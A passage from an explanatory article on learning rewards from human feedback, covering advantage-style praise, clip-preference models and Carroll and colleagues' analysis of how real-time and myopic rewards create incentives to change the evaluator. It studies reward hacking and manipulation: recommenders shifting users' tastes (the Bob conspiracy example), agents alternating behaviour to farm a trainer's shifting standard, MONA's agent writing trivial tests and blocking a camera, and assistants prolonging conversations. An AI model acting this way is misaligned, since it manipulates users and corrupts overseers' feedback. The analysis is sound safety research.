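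With 107 trainers, success rates were now similar for all discount factors below 1, and highest for γ = 0.99. Looking further ahead also helped agents cope with changes to the task. The researchers tested the agents that had learned the route by starting them in each of ten cells off it. Of the 19 such agents trained with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten. When the researchers blocked the usual route, nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 trained with γ = 0.9 and none trained with a lower γ. The successful agents had apparently learned where the trainer wanted them to go as well as which moves the trainer liked, although some may simply have explored more of the maze.

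The remedy worked less well when the agent could not recalculate every cell's value at each step, which is normally the case in large problems. An agent that calculated mainly for nearby cells took 272 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for one that recalculated every cell. The trainer had rewarded it in places it had already visited, so it assigned them high values and kept returning to them. Knox and Stone therefore recommended short-sighted learning for the applications of the time and treated longer horizons as a research problem.

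### Praise depends on what the agent did before

So far the trainer's reward has been a fixed function of the situation and the action, as in the door example. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people reward this way. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. Each participant learned that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and watched it behave accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. Participants scored each step from −50 to 50.

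For the first step of that third round, the mean score was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. On average, participants praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise. The experiment shows that their standard depends on the agent's earlier behaviour, which means that the agent's behaviour can shift it. It does not follow anyone through a change of standard, because each participant saw only one kind of dog.

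MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage. Let Q^π(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards, and let V^π(s) be the expected return from following π straight away. The advantage is

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s),

or how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose that in some state a poor action is worth 0, a middling one 5 and the best one 10.

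| Action | Worth | Advantage while the agent nearly always takes the poor action | Advantage once it nearly always takes the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Middling | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Best | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The middling action gets praise at first and criticism later. Praise for the best action fades to nothing as the agent adopts it, so the trainer doesn't have to reward good behaviour forever.

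The COACH algorithm uses the trainer's signal directly to adjust the policy. A positive signal makes the recent action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves its probability unchanged. If the signal equals the advantage under the current policy, COACH converges to a policy that small changes cannot improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a version that also credits earlier actions. Real trainers cannot see the policy, so they have to estimate it from what the agent does.

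One of the researchers used COACH to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simpler ones, and it unlearned a correct response after being praised for it. The trainer had rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, and later gave it a single reward for doing so. Because this reward was weaker, TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying, and the robot drove off. The trainer was an expert who knew both algorithms, so this demonstration is better evidence of how the problem arises than of how often it occurs.

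### Adding up advantages

Advantages can serve as rewards if the baseline stays fixed. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, prove that replacing every reward with its advantage relative to one fixed policy lowers the value of all policies by the same amount from any given starting state, so their ranking stays the same. This guarantee can fail if the baseline moves, the signals contain an unknown constant, or the trainer is wrong about how the world works.

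The table above shows the effect of a moving baseline. Suppose the agent tries the middling and best actions ten times each while it still performs badly, and later takes the best action 90 times and the middling one twice. The average signal is then (50 − 10)/12, or 3.3, for the middling action and 100/100, or 1, for the best. A program that treats these averages as rewards will return to the middling action, even though the trainer ranked the best action higher throughout.

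An agent that could predict how the trainer's expectations shift could also gain reward by alternating between poor and good behaviour. For example, a trainer might take ten steps to get used to a new level of behaviour and scold half as hard as they praise. An agent that switches from the best action to the poor one then loses 5 points a step for ten steps, and gains 10 points a step for ten steps when it switches back. Each cycle earns a net 50 points, while steady good behaviour earns nothing. This is another positive loop, but it depends on the trainer's cognitive state instead of a maze.

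Comparing signals given close together removes part of the problem. In the example, the best action scores 5 points more than the middling one both early and late, so the difference stays the same when the baseline moves. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, apply this idea to recordings of 50 people who each guided agents in three video games for five to ten minutes. They suspected that people praise exploration early and later punish it for not leading to the goal. Clips that looked nearly identical but came from different moments received very different scores, though tiredness and inattention could also cause this.

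Their method turns the scores into comparisons, but only between clips from the same five-second window, and treats differences below 5% of the scale as ties. It then trains a reward model that keeps guiding the agent after the person has left. For the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, this beat fitting the raw scores in all three games, and removing the window made the agents worse. Across all 50 people, it did slightly worse than raw scores in one game. Ji and Chen got better results in that game by having the 50 people's reward models vote, which amounts to replacing one trainer's standard with a group's.

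The trainer's expectations also depend on whether the agent appears to be learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and responsiveness led people to exaggerate their demonstrations and adjust their timing. The review is small and selective, but it suggests that a designer cannot work out the trainer's baseline from the agent's true policy alone.

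### Three ways to judge a clip

Many systems learn from comparisons between short clips of behaviour instead of from live key presses. Fitting a reward model then requires an assumption about what people compare. Let a clip run from state s₀ to state s_L, with rewards r₀ to r_{L−1}. Researchers have proposed three main ways to score a clip, and they usually feed the difference between two clips' scores into the Bradley-Terry formula.

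- **Partial return:** r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{L−1}, the sum of the rewards within the clip.
- **Regret:** the sum of V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t) over the clip's steps, where the star means that the agent acts optimally afterwards. Lower is better.
- **Bootstrapped return:** r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{L−1} + V(s_L), where V is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come.

Regret is the negative of the summed advantage, measured against the best possible policy instead of the agent's current one. If outcomes are deterministic, it equals V\*(s₀) minus the clip's total reward and minus V\*(s_L).

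Suppose each step costs 1 point until the agent reaches a goal, and three clips each show two steps.

| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from 4 steps away to 6 | −2 | 4 | −8 |
| Moves from 6 steps away to 4 | −2 | 0 | −6 |
| Moves from 10 steps away to 8 | −2 | 0 | −10 |

The clips have the same partial return. Regret ranks the last clip above the first because the agent makes no mistakes in the last clip. Bootstrapped return ranks the first clip above the last because the agent ends up nearer the goal in the first.

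Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared how well partial return and regret predicted human choices in a simulated delivery task. Regret predicted them better, and the rewards learned with it produced better policies. The dataset contained 1,812 preferences, according to Knox's slides for the talk *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*. This is reasonable evidence against partial return, but the task was small and its outcomes were certain. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that regret assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less plausible where they lack expertise. Regret also assumes that people judge a decision by its quality rather than its outcome, so they would consider a lottery ticket a bad purchase even if it won.

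Later work has mostly accepted the criticism without settling on a replacement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids simulating human labels with partial return because partial return does not match human judgments. *SP3O* (2026) notes that most methods still rely on partial return and proposes a compromise between it and regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to get people to judge the way the algorithm assumes, which may make the labels easier to interpret but also changes the evaluator.

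### When the person uses another formula

Marklund and Van Roy worked out what happens when the learner assumes one formula and the person uses another. Their results assume unlimited comparisons. For people who choose by regret, the results also assume that the learner knows how the environment works.

| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
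|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Correct goals | Can fail | Correct goals |
| Regret, true beliefs | Correct goals | Correct goals | Correct goals |
| Regret, false beliefs | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Bootstrapped return | Can fail | Can fail | Correct goals |

Chess illustrates the failure in the bottom left cell. Someone who cares only about winning will often prefer clips in which the agent captures the opponent's queen, because they expect a win to follow. A learner that assumes partial return may assign reward to the capture itself, even though the person's preference reflected their forecast of a win. If it then sums this reward over a game, it may pursue captures at the expense of winning.

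The opposite error occurs when people judge a clip only by the rewards within it, but the learner assumes they judge it by regret. Suppose an agent can stay in a good place at a tiny cost per step, or move for free to a bad place where every step costs 1 point. On that single step, moving looks better, so people prefer it. The learner takes their preference as evidence that moving is the better long-term decision, and ends up in the bad place.

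False beliefs can lead a regret-based learner to infer the wrong reward, because regret depends on what the person thinks is optimal. If someone wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid will reappear on the right, next to some treasure, they will approve of moves to the left. A learner that knows the grid has walls, and assumes the person does too, will infer that the person values the left edge for its own sake. Under the bootstrapped model, V includes the mistaken expectation, while r still represents the person's desire for treasure.

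This separation could help when evaluators change. If a person's choices reverse between January and June, their goals may have changed, or they may only have learned something about the world. The bootstrapped model can in principle distinguish the two if each period supplies enough data to estimate r and V separately. But even on the 25-cell grid in Marklund and Van Roy's simulation, the learner needed about 15,000 comparisons to recover the rewards with an average error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing only clips that end in the same state speeds this up, because V then cancels out.

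Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret and the learner models them that way, unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the optimal policies, because an optimal step always has zero regret. If the learner instead assumes partial return, comparing clips of equal length cannot determine whether to add a constant to every step's reward. Knox and colleagues warn that a constant error of this kind can be catastrophic in tasks of variable length, and suggest adding clips that continue after the task has ended, where every step should score zero. Chat assistants' answers are usually scored one at a time, which Knox and colleagues describe as setting the discount factor γ to 0. They argue that the learned score is better understood as an estimated advantage than as a reward, because acting on the highest advantage requires no summing. The warning about constant errors applies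 here too, because if a developer adds up these scores over a whole conversation and most are positive, the assistant can raise its total by prolonging the conversation.

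## Scoring each step by the evaluator of that moment

Someone who trains a robot by key press judges each move by the standard they hold at that second, and someone scrolling through a news app decides whether to click in whatever mood they happen to be in. A designer who adds up these signals as they arrive has adopted the rule that Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

U_RT(ξ) = the sum over t of R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

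where θt is the evaluator's cognitive state at step t. Each step gets its score from the person as they are at that step.

This rule is appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. It also handles the case of the thermostat's new tenant, since the reward favours 64°F from the moment they move in. If the evaluator changes only by drift, the system cannot influence who does the scoring, so the best it can do is serve the current evaluator at each step.

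Under real-time reward, future scores count as well as present ones, so the system may do something the person objects to today if it expects high enough scores later. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) asks whether an AI companion should cater to its user's immediate preferences or challenge them for the user's long-term benefit. Real-time reward favors whichever course produces the higher total score.

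### Why recommenders come close to this rule

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning usually base their reward on engagement, such as clicks. The click at step t comes from the user in their state at step t. Adding up clicks therefore adds up real-time scores, provided that clicks fairly reflect how the user evaluates a recommendation.

The match depends on further assumptions that Carroll and colleagues state: the user's history reveals their cognitive state, users in the same state respond to recommendations in the same way, and the training covers the states that later users will be in. If the history reveals too little, the learned reward is an arbitrary blend of scores from different states. The comparison applies to systems that plan beyond the next response, whereas most recommenders in use when they wrote optimised only that response. It would also apply to a chat assistant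 whose developers collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply and trained it to maximise the total over a conversation.

Even a perfect record of clicks would not show which of the user's wants the clicks reflect. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes immediate urges, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, all of which a person has at the same time. Clicks plausibly reflect urges more than the others.

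Such a recommender system can learn to change people without being programmed to do so. To predict future clicks, it has to learn how users respond to what they see, including how their tastes and moods shift. It can then choose recommendations that shift those tastes and moods in ways that lead to more clicks. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that a platform may learn which emotional states increase engagement.

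### Bob over longer runs

Bob starts in his natural state, so he scores the first showing of conspiracy content −100 and each consecutive showing after that 100. If the system shows it at every step, the real-time total over H steps is −100 + 100(H − 1). If the system does nothing, he scores every step 10 and the total is 10H.

| Horizon | System never shows the content | System always shows the content |
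|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

When the horizon is three steps or longer, always showing the content is the best policy. Waiting a step before starting would replace a score of 100 with 10, and stopping later would replace a score of 100 with −100. With an unlimited horizon, always showing the content is best when the discount factor γ is above 0.55, which is a low threshold by the standards of reinforcement learning.

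Natural Bob objects to all ten showings in the last row, but under real-time reward he scores only the first, because that showing changes his preferences and the changed Bob scores the other nine. Under the same calculation, the personal trainer nudges tired Diana off her couch, which many people would welcome.

Influencing the evaluator can also raise the real-time total when the system's task is harmless. Carroll and colleagues imagine a video game in which a person and a robot make soup. Each soup takes three onions and one plate. The player gets θ points of enjoyment for every onion they deliver and 1 − θ for every plate, where θ lies between 0 and 1. Delivering either item makes the player enjoy delivering it more, so each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0. A player who cares only about plates can get one point per soup, while a player who cares only about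 onions can get three. The robot can therefore raise the real-time total by blocking the plates until the player gives up and carries onions. Three onions move a player who started at θ = 0 to θ = 0.875.

### Influence and influence incentives, formally

Carroll and colleagues write ξ^θ for the sequence of cognitive states in a run, (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1}), and π_noop for the inaction policy.

A policy π influences the evaluator if

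P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop).

An objective U creates an influence incentive if this inequality holds for every policy that is optimal under U.

For Bob at a horizon of three, inaction leads to (natural, natural, natural) with certainty, and always showing the content leads to (natural, influenced, influenced). Always showing it is the only optimal policy, so real-time reward creates an influence incentive. At a horizon of two, inaction is optimal, so there is no such incentive. If influenced Bob scored the content 120, both policies would earn 20 over two steps. There would still be no influence incentive, because the definition requires every optimal policy to influence him, but a system could just as well pick the policy that does.

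The definition is broader than earlier ones, which require that the system gain from controlling the evaluator's state. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for being unpredictable. The optimal policy acts at random, so it shows Bob the content about half the time and influences him. The system gains nothing from his conversion, yet Carroll and colleagues count this as an influence incentive, because successfully optimising the objective will change Bob. This seems the better definition for a designer who wants to know what will happen to users, though the designer can't use it to determine whether the system would put effort into changing them.

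### Why any lasting gain is eventually enough

Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward leads to influence in a whole class of problems with finitely many states and actions, two cognitive states and no randomness. In these problems, the person leaves the initial cognitive state only if the system takes a certain influencing action in a certain situation, which the system can reach, and the person can never go back. Bob can go back, so his case belongs to the class only if we assume that a single showing converts him permanently.

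Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless run. Suppose that, once the person has changed, some policy achieves an r̄ that exceeds the best r̄ achievable without ever changing the person by more than some ε > 0. Then, by their Theorem 1, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

1. With finitely many situations and no randomness, a fixed policy sooner or later repeats the same cycle, so its long-run average exists.
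2. Consider a policy that takes the shortest route to the situation where influence is possible, changes the person, and then follows the policy with the high average. Whatever the opening steps cost, their effect on the average shrinks to nothing as the run gets longer.
3. This policy's average therefore beats that of every policy that leaves the person alone by more than ε. Over a long enough run of h steps, its total is ahead by more than εh, so no policy that leaves the person alone can be optimal.

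If changing the person loses C points once and then gains g points per step, the gains offset the loss after C/g steps. Converting Bob loses 110 points, because the first step yields −100 instead of 10, and then gains 90 per step. The gains exceed the loss in the second step after his conversion, so the result flips at a horizon of three. If the loss were 10,000 points and the gain 0.1 per step, offsetting it would take 100,000 steps. The theorem guarantees that a long enough horizon exists, but not that a given product uses one. It also assumes no discounting. With γ = 0.99, a gain of one point per step is worth at most 99 points at the time of the change, however long it lasts.

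Few real people meet the theorem's formal conditions, because they waver, relapse and have more than two states of mind. But the same accounting applies whenever keeping someone in a higher-scoring state gains more reward than it gives up, as the original Bob example shows. The condition that matters is a lasting gain, whether it comes from a pupil learning to enjoy mathematics or a user becoming easier to please.

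When engagement is the reward, the initial loss may be small. Suppose a user clicks on one item in ten and would click on four in ten if angry. If it takes 50 provocative items to make them angry and they click on none, the system loses five clicks, which it recovers within the next 17 items. A user who hates an item as much as natural Bob hates conspiracy content can only decline to click, which scores zero, or leave the app.

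### Overruling two selves who agree

Bob's two selves disagree, so any policy must go against one of them. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the selves agree, yet maximizing real-time reward produces a policy that goes against both. At each step, the system can do nothing, which keeps the person in their original state or returns them to it, or it can influence them, which puts them in a changed state. The original self scores inaction 5 and influence 0, while the changed self scores them 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction at every step, so the problem is not normatively ambiguous. The policy that maximizes real-time reward nevertheless influences the person at every step except the last. Over ten steps, starting in the original state, this policy totals 185, compared with 50 for constant inaction.

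| | System never influences | System influences at every step but the last |
|---|---|---|
| By the original self's scores throughout | 50 | 5 |
| By the changed self's scores throughout | 250 | 205 |
| By the scores of whoever is present | 50 | 185 |

Both selves think the influencing policy is 45 points worse than inaction. It still gets a higher real-time reward because the changed self scores everything 20 points higher, and the system gets those points by making sure the changed self does the scoring. If we subtracted 20 from both of the changed self's scores, real-time reward would favour inaction too. We cannot determine whether to make this subtraction by comparing answers.

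An earlier result has the same cause. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that learns its reward function by asking a parent which career to pursue. The banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1. The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother loses the agent one point under either reward function. The agent asks her anyway, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can shift the reward function it expects to learn. They prove that a process is riggable exactly when some consistent relabelling of the reward functions (an affine map) would make the agent's best policy certain to do worse than an alternative under all of them. The theorem doesn't apply directly to real-time reward, because their agent scores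 the whole run by the reward function it ends up with instead of scoring step by step. In both settings, though, an agent that can influence which reward function scores it will give up some reward to get one that scores it higher.

Overruling the two selves may not always be wrong. Suppose a person finds workouts dull whether or not they are fit, but enjoys everything more when they are fit. On any evening, both selves would rather skip the workout, by 5 points. The extra 20 points then look like a good reason to nudge them. In a DR-MDP, a self scores situations and actions but cannot separately score the change from one cognitive state to another. Someone who would like to become the fitter self can express this only by giving the nudge a higher score. If the designer asked them to take this into account and they still preferred inaction, overruling them is hard to defend. If they scored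 only the evening, the sum includes a benefit they left out. Carroll and colleagues think the person should make the final comparison between their possible selves, and the scores should already reflect it.

### Adding up moments and comparing selves

Carroll and colleagues argue that real-time reward makes sense only if well-being adds up over time and a person's different selves score on the same scale. Philosophers and economists dispute both premises.

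The philosopher James Griffin criticised the "totting-up" view of well-being, on which a life is as good as the sum of its moments. A decade that improves from 2 to 8 has the same total as one that declines from 8 to 2, but many people would prefer the first. This objection applies to every rule that sums rewards, including all the others that Carroll and colleagues consider. A designer can address the objection at least partly by letting scores depend on the whole history, so that a good year counts for more after a bad one.

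The need for a common scale is harder to avoid. The economist John Harsanyi needed one in 1953, when he studied welfare under changing tastes and grounded it in what people say they prefer. Bob's example shows that the result depends on the scale. Suppose we divide influenced Bob's scores by ten, so that he scores the content 10 and inaction −10. Always showing the content then earns 10H − 110, which is 110 points less than inaction at every horizon. Subtracting 90 from his original scores has the same effect. Either way, he still wants the content at every step, but the system no longer has a reason to convert him.

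Under drift, the subtraction would make no difference, because influenced Bob would score the same number of steps whatever the system did. Dividing by ten could still matter if the system had to trade off one self's interests against the other's. Influence therefore makes the rule depend on the zero point of each self's scale as well as the size of its units. A designer could also weight the selves unequally, but would then have to justify the weights.

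Some comparisons between selves are easier to believe than others. Diana is tired on some evenings and energised on others, and remembers both. If she says in both moods that the energised evenings are better, that is decent evidence that they are. Asking Bob would help less because his beliefs have changed, and his earlier and later selves are each likely to attribute the other's satisfaction to a mistake.

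### If the numbers are right

A defender of real-time reward can accept both premises and reply that converting Bob is right if his numbers are correct. Carroll and colleagues answer that this defense also requires methods of learning rewards accurate enough for us to trust comparisons between different times, and they doubt such methods exist.

The defence is stronger than it first sounds if we read it as a conditional claim. Suppose that 100 means ten times as good for Bob as 10, and that nothing matters except how good each moment is for him. Then nine excellent steps outweigh one awful one. Our discomfort may come from facts not reflected in the numbers, such as that the conspiracy theories are false or that believers harm others. Diana's case has the same numbers and few people find it disturbing, so Bob's case alone is weak evidence against the rule.

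But the defence is little help to a designer whose numbers come from clicks or ratings. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* argues that basing welfare on preferences becomes fragile when an AI system shapes the preferences it observes. The paper also holds that it matters whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still change their goals. Real-time reward reflects these things only if the person at each step happens to score them.

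The defender might add that if conversion were really so bad for natural Bob, he should have scored it lower than −100. Over ten steps, any score below −800 would have prevented it, and every extra step lowers that threshold by 90 points. Carroll and colleagues reply that this lets natural Bob choose his score in response to influenced Bob's, and that influenced Bob must then be allowed to do the same. Over ten steps, inaction earns 100 and the exchange could go like this:

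| Latest change | Total if the system always shows the content | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob lowers his score for the content to −900 | 0 | Inaction |
| Influenced Bob raises his to 120 | 180 | Influence |
| Natural Bob lowers his to −1000 | 80 | Inaction |
| Influenced Bob raises his to 130 | 170 | Influence |

A person's selves can work against each other with no natural end. This kind of conflict is familiar from the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) draws on his work to explain inconsistencies in what people prefer over time, and treats an individual's decision as a kind of social choice among influences on the self.

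Natural Bob could also give a very low score honestly. He values ten steps of conspiracy content at −1000, and he might assign the whole amount to the first step because that step leads to the rest. Inaction would then have the higher total. But if every self may include all the remaining steps in each score, influenced Bob can enter 900 at the second step, 800 at the third and so on, for a total of 4500. Influence then totals 3500, while inaction totals 550 by the same method. The method also counts the later steps many times, so a designer who wants to add up the scores has to ask for scores that each cover only one step.

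The argument about inflated scores shows that people's reports become unreliable once their selves know how the system will use them. It doesn't rule out a true common scale, so it doesn't refute the defender's conditional claim. A scale with fixed ends would at least stop the escalation. If both Bobs exaggerate as far as a scale from −100 to 100 allows, natural Bob raises his score for inaction to 100, and leaving him alone beats converting him by 200 points at any horizon. But by the same arithmetic, a Bob who started out influenced would stay influenced, and tired Diana would stay on her couch. The scores would no longer indicate which state is better for the person.

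## The horizon: whether short-sighted systems leave the evaluator alone

Converting Bob costs a system 110 points at once and pays off only from the third step. A designer could therefore try to protect him by making the system ignore everything after the next step. Carroll and colleagues call this objective myopic reward. At each step t, the system chooses the action with the highest expected value of

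R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

which is real-time reward with a horizon of one step, or with a discount factor γ of 0.

A myopic system leaves natural Bob alone for as long as it runs, because he scores inaction 10 and conspiracy content −100. But if Bob already believes the theories when the system starts, he scores the content 100, and the system shows it to him at every step. If it had done nothing, he would have returned to his natural state, so the system influences him by preventing that change. A myopic trainer also never nudges tired Diana off her couch.

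Other researchers have proposed the opposite remedy, which is to lengthen the horizon so that the system takes account of harm that appears later.

### What short-sighted training removes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops the short-sighted proposal for agents built on language models. It addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designer would not want. The agent maximises only the next value of r_I + r_A, where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent therefore gains nothing from controlling later states or rewards.

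In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which its program could easily pass. The researchers then trained it on the same rewards but stopped the program's reward from counting towards the choice of tests. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. Writing the tests is a fair analogue of influencing an evaluator, because the tests determine how the program is later scored.

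With this method, the agent cannot learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to foresee its value. In a small grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole and could earn a second point by blocking the camera that ended the episode. The agent was more likely to block the camera when its horizon was longer, but it needed a longer horizon to do the task well when the overseer's estimates were noisy. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time.

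A short horizon doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. An assistant that flatters a user can earn approval for that same reply, and an agent can gain by misleading the overseer about the action under review. r_A is also weaker when the evaluator can change, because the overseer judges future prospects by their current standards. Natural Bob would give a low rating to an action that converts him, but influenced Bob would approve of further actions like it.

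### Three effects of a longer horizon

Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two proposals by separating three effects of the horizon.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible without ruling any out. If it takes six steps to teach someone a difficult concept or to manipulate their preferences, a system trained in runs of five steps never has time to do either.

It also gives influence more time to repay its cost, as in Bob's case.

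Finally, a longer horizon can include later harm in the total. If influencing the evaluator raises the score now and lowers it later, a system with a short horizon counts only the gain. One example is clickbait, which attracts people at first but makes them lose trust in the recommendations. The following numbers are illustrative.

| | Score for news | Score for clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting user | 5 | 8 |
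| Disillusioned user | 1 | 0 |

Suppose clickbait leaves the user disillusioned at the next step, while news keeps or restores their trust. A myopic system shows a trusting user clickbait for 8 points, then shows the disillusioned user news for 1 point, then returns to clickbait. It averages 4.5 points per step, whereas showing news every time would average 5. A system that plans two steps ahead calculates that clickbait then news yields 8 + 1 = 9 points, while news then clickbait yields 5 + 8 = 13, so it shows news. At the next step it makes the same comparison and shows news again, so it never shows the clickbait it planned.

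If the run actually ends after a fixed number of steps, the best policy shows news until the last step and then shows clickbait, because there are no later scores for it to lower. A "horizon of ten" can mean either a run of ten steps or a system that always plans ten steps ahead, and the two can lead to different behaviour.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and a test there was successful. They also point out that making someone addicted to a feed takes many steps, so a system with a horizon of one cannot plan it, but a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough to reward addiction.

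### Influence that pays only at middling horizons

Carroll and colleagues also work through a case in which all three effects occur in turn. At the first step, the system commits to either inaction or influence for the whole run. Inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence earns −10, −10, 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one point each step. The person's cognitive state changes only after the second step, so the unchanged person scores both of the −10s, and a system with a horizon of one cannot bring the change about. For H of 3 or more, the total for influence is

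−20 + (9 + 8 + … + (12 − H)) = −H²/2 + 23H/2 − 41.

| Horizon | Total for influence | Total for inaction | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 | Inaction |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Inaction |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence |
| 10 | 24 | 10 | Influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Inaction |

Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. This is consistent with the theorem that a lasting gain eventually justifies influence, because the gain here is temporary. If the system plans ten steps ahead but the run lasts thirty, it commits to influence and receives a total reward of −146, whereas inaction would have yielded 30.

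A designer who tested horizons of 3 and 20 would find no influence at either and might wrongly conclude that the horizons in between were safe. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one. They consider such cases contrived, and expect most real kinds of influence to switch between optimal and suboptimal only a few times as the horizon grows. But a real product can influence people in many ways at once, and each may switch at different horizons.

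### How an outer loop can undo short-sightedness

Setting γ to 0 does not guarantee a short-sighted system. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that can improve their scores by changing the data they will later receive. A recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately if its users become more predictable. Krueger et al. call the incentive to make such changes hidden if a learner would not act on it more often than chance, however much it was trained.

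One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. An agent that maximises only its immediate reward should defect, which counts as passing the test. Cooperation would show that training had rewarded the agent for its effect on later steps.

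Agents trained by ordinary myopic reinforcement learning passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth. Although the inner algorithm still used γ = 0, the agents often learned to cooperate when populations were large and replacement was frequent. In a similar test with a prediction task, the outer loop favoured bad guesses that made later targets easier to predict.

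Krueger and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. First, if the outer loop compares agents after several steps, those that cooperated earlier are already receiving the benefit, so the loop copies them. They tested this with a different outer loop that maximised the summed reward over an interval, and cooperation emerged only when the interval was longer than one step. Second, an agent cooperating now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to have a higher reward even in a one-step comparison.

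This correlation can mislead a single agent with no outer loop. Q-learning with γ = 0 estimates the average next reward of each move. An agent that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for −0.5. It may then wrongly estimate that cooperating is at least as good as defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time, but the researchers had chosen starting conditions that made this possible. Without those conditions, the agent always learned to defect.

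They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits a different learner. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level seen without an outer loop, except in some small populations with very frequent replacement.

The remedy failed in their simulation of a news site. The simulated readers always became more interested in a type of article after seeing it, and they returned more often if they liked what they saw. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The researchers programmed the readers' reactions and describe the simulation as extremely crude, so the result shows what a training loop can do but not how real readers respond.

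Perhaps few companies train recommenders in exactly this way, but many compare versions on live users. If a company runs two versions for several weeks and keeps the one with better retention, it selects for effects on users over those weeks, even if each version predicts only the next click.

### Retraining on long-term predictions

A system that makes one choice at a time can also acquire a long horizon if it maximises a long-term metric. Recommenders commonly predict such a metric for each candidate item, such as watch time over the rest of the session, and show the item with the highest prediction. Carroll and colleagues argue that a company that repeatedly retrains such a system on its own data is performing policy iteration, a standard method for finding the best long-horizon policy. In their account, the prediction estimates Q^π(s, a), the expected long-term metric when the system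 shows item a to a user in state s and then follows its current policy π.

1. The company deploys π and records what follows each recommendation.
2. It trains a predictor on these records, which estimates Q^π.
3. It deploys a new policy that picks the item with the highest predicted Q^π in every state. Making the better choice once and then following π is at least as good as following π throughout. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so the new policy does at least as well as π from every state.
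4. It repeats the process. If the numbers of states and actions are finite and the predictions are accurate, the policies eventually become optimal for the long-term metric.

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) had already described one round of this loop as a policy improvement step.

Bob's case shows how the loop can lead to influence. Suppose the metric sums his real-time scores over the rest of a ten-step run, and the predictor receives his cognitive state and the number of steps left as inputs. The starting version does nothing except for rare random showings.

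| Version that produced the data | Predicted total if the system shows natural Bob the content first | Predicted total if it does nothing first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | −120 | 100 |
| After one retraining | 800 | 100 |

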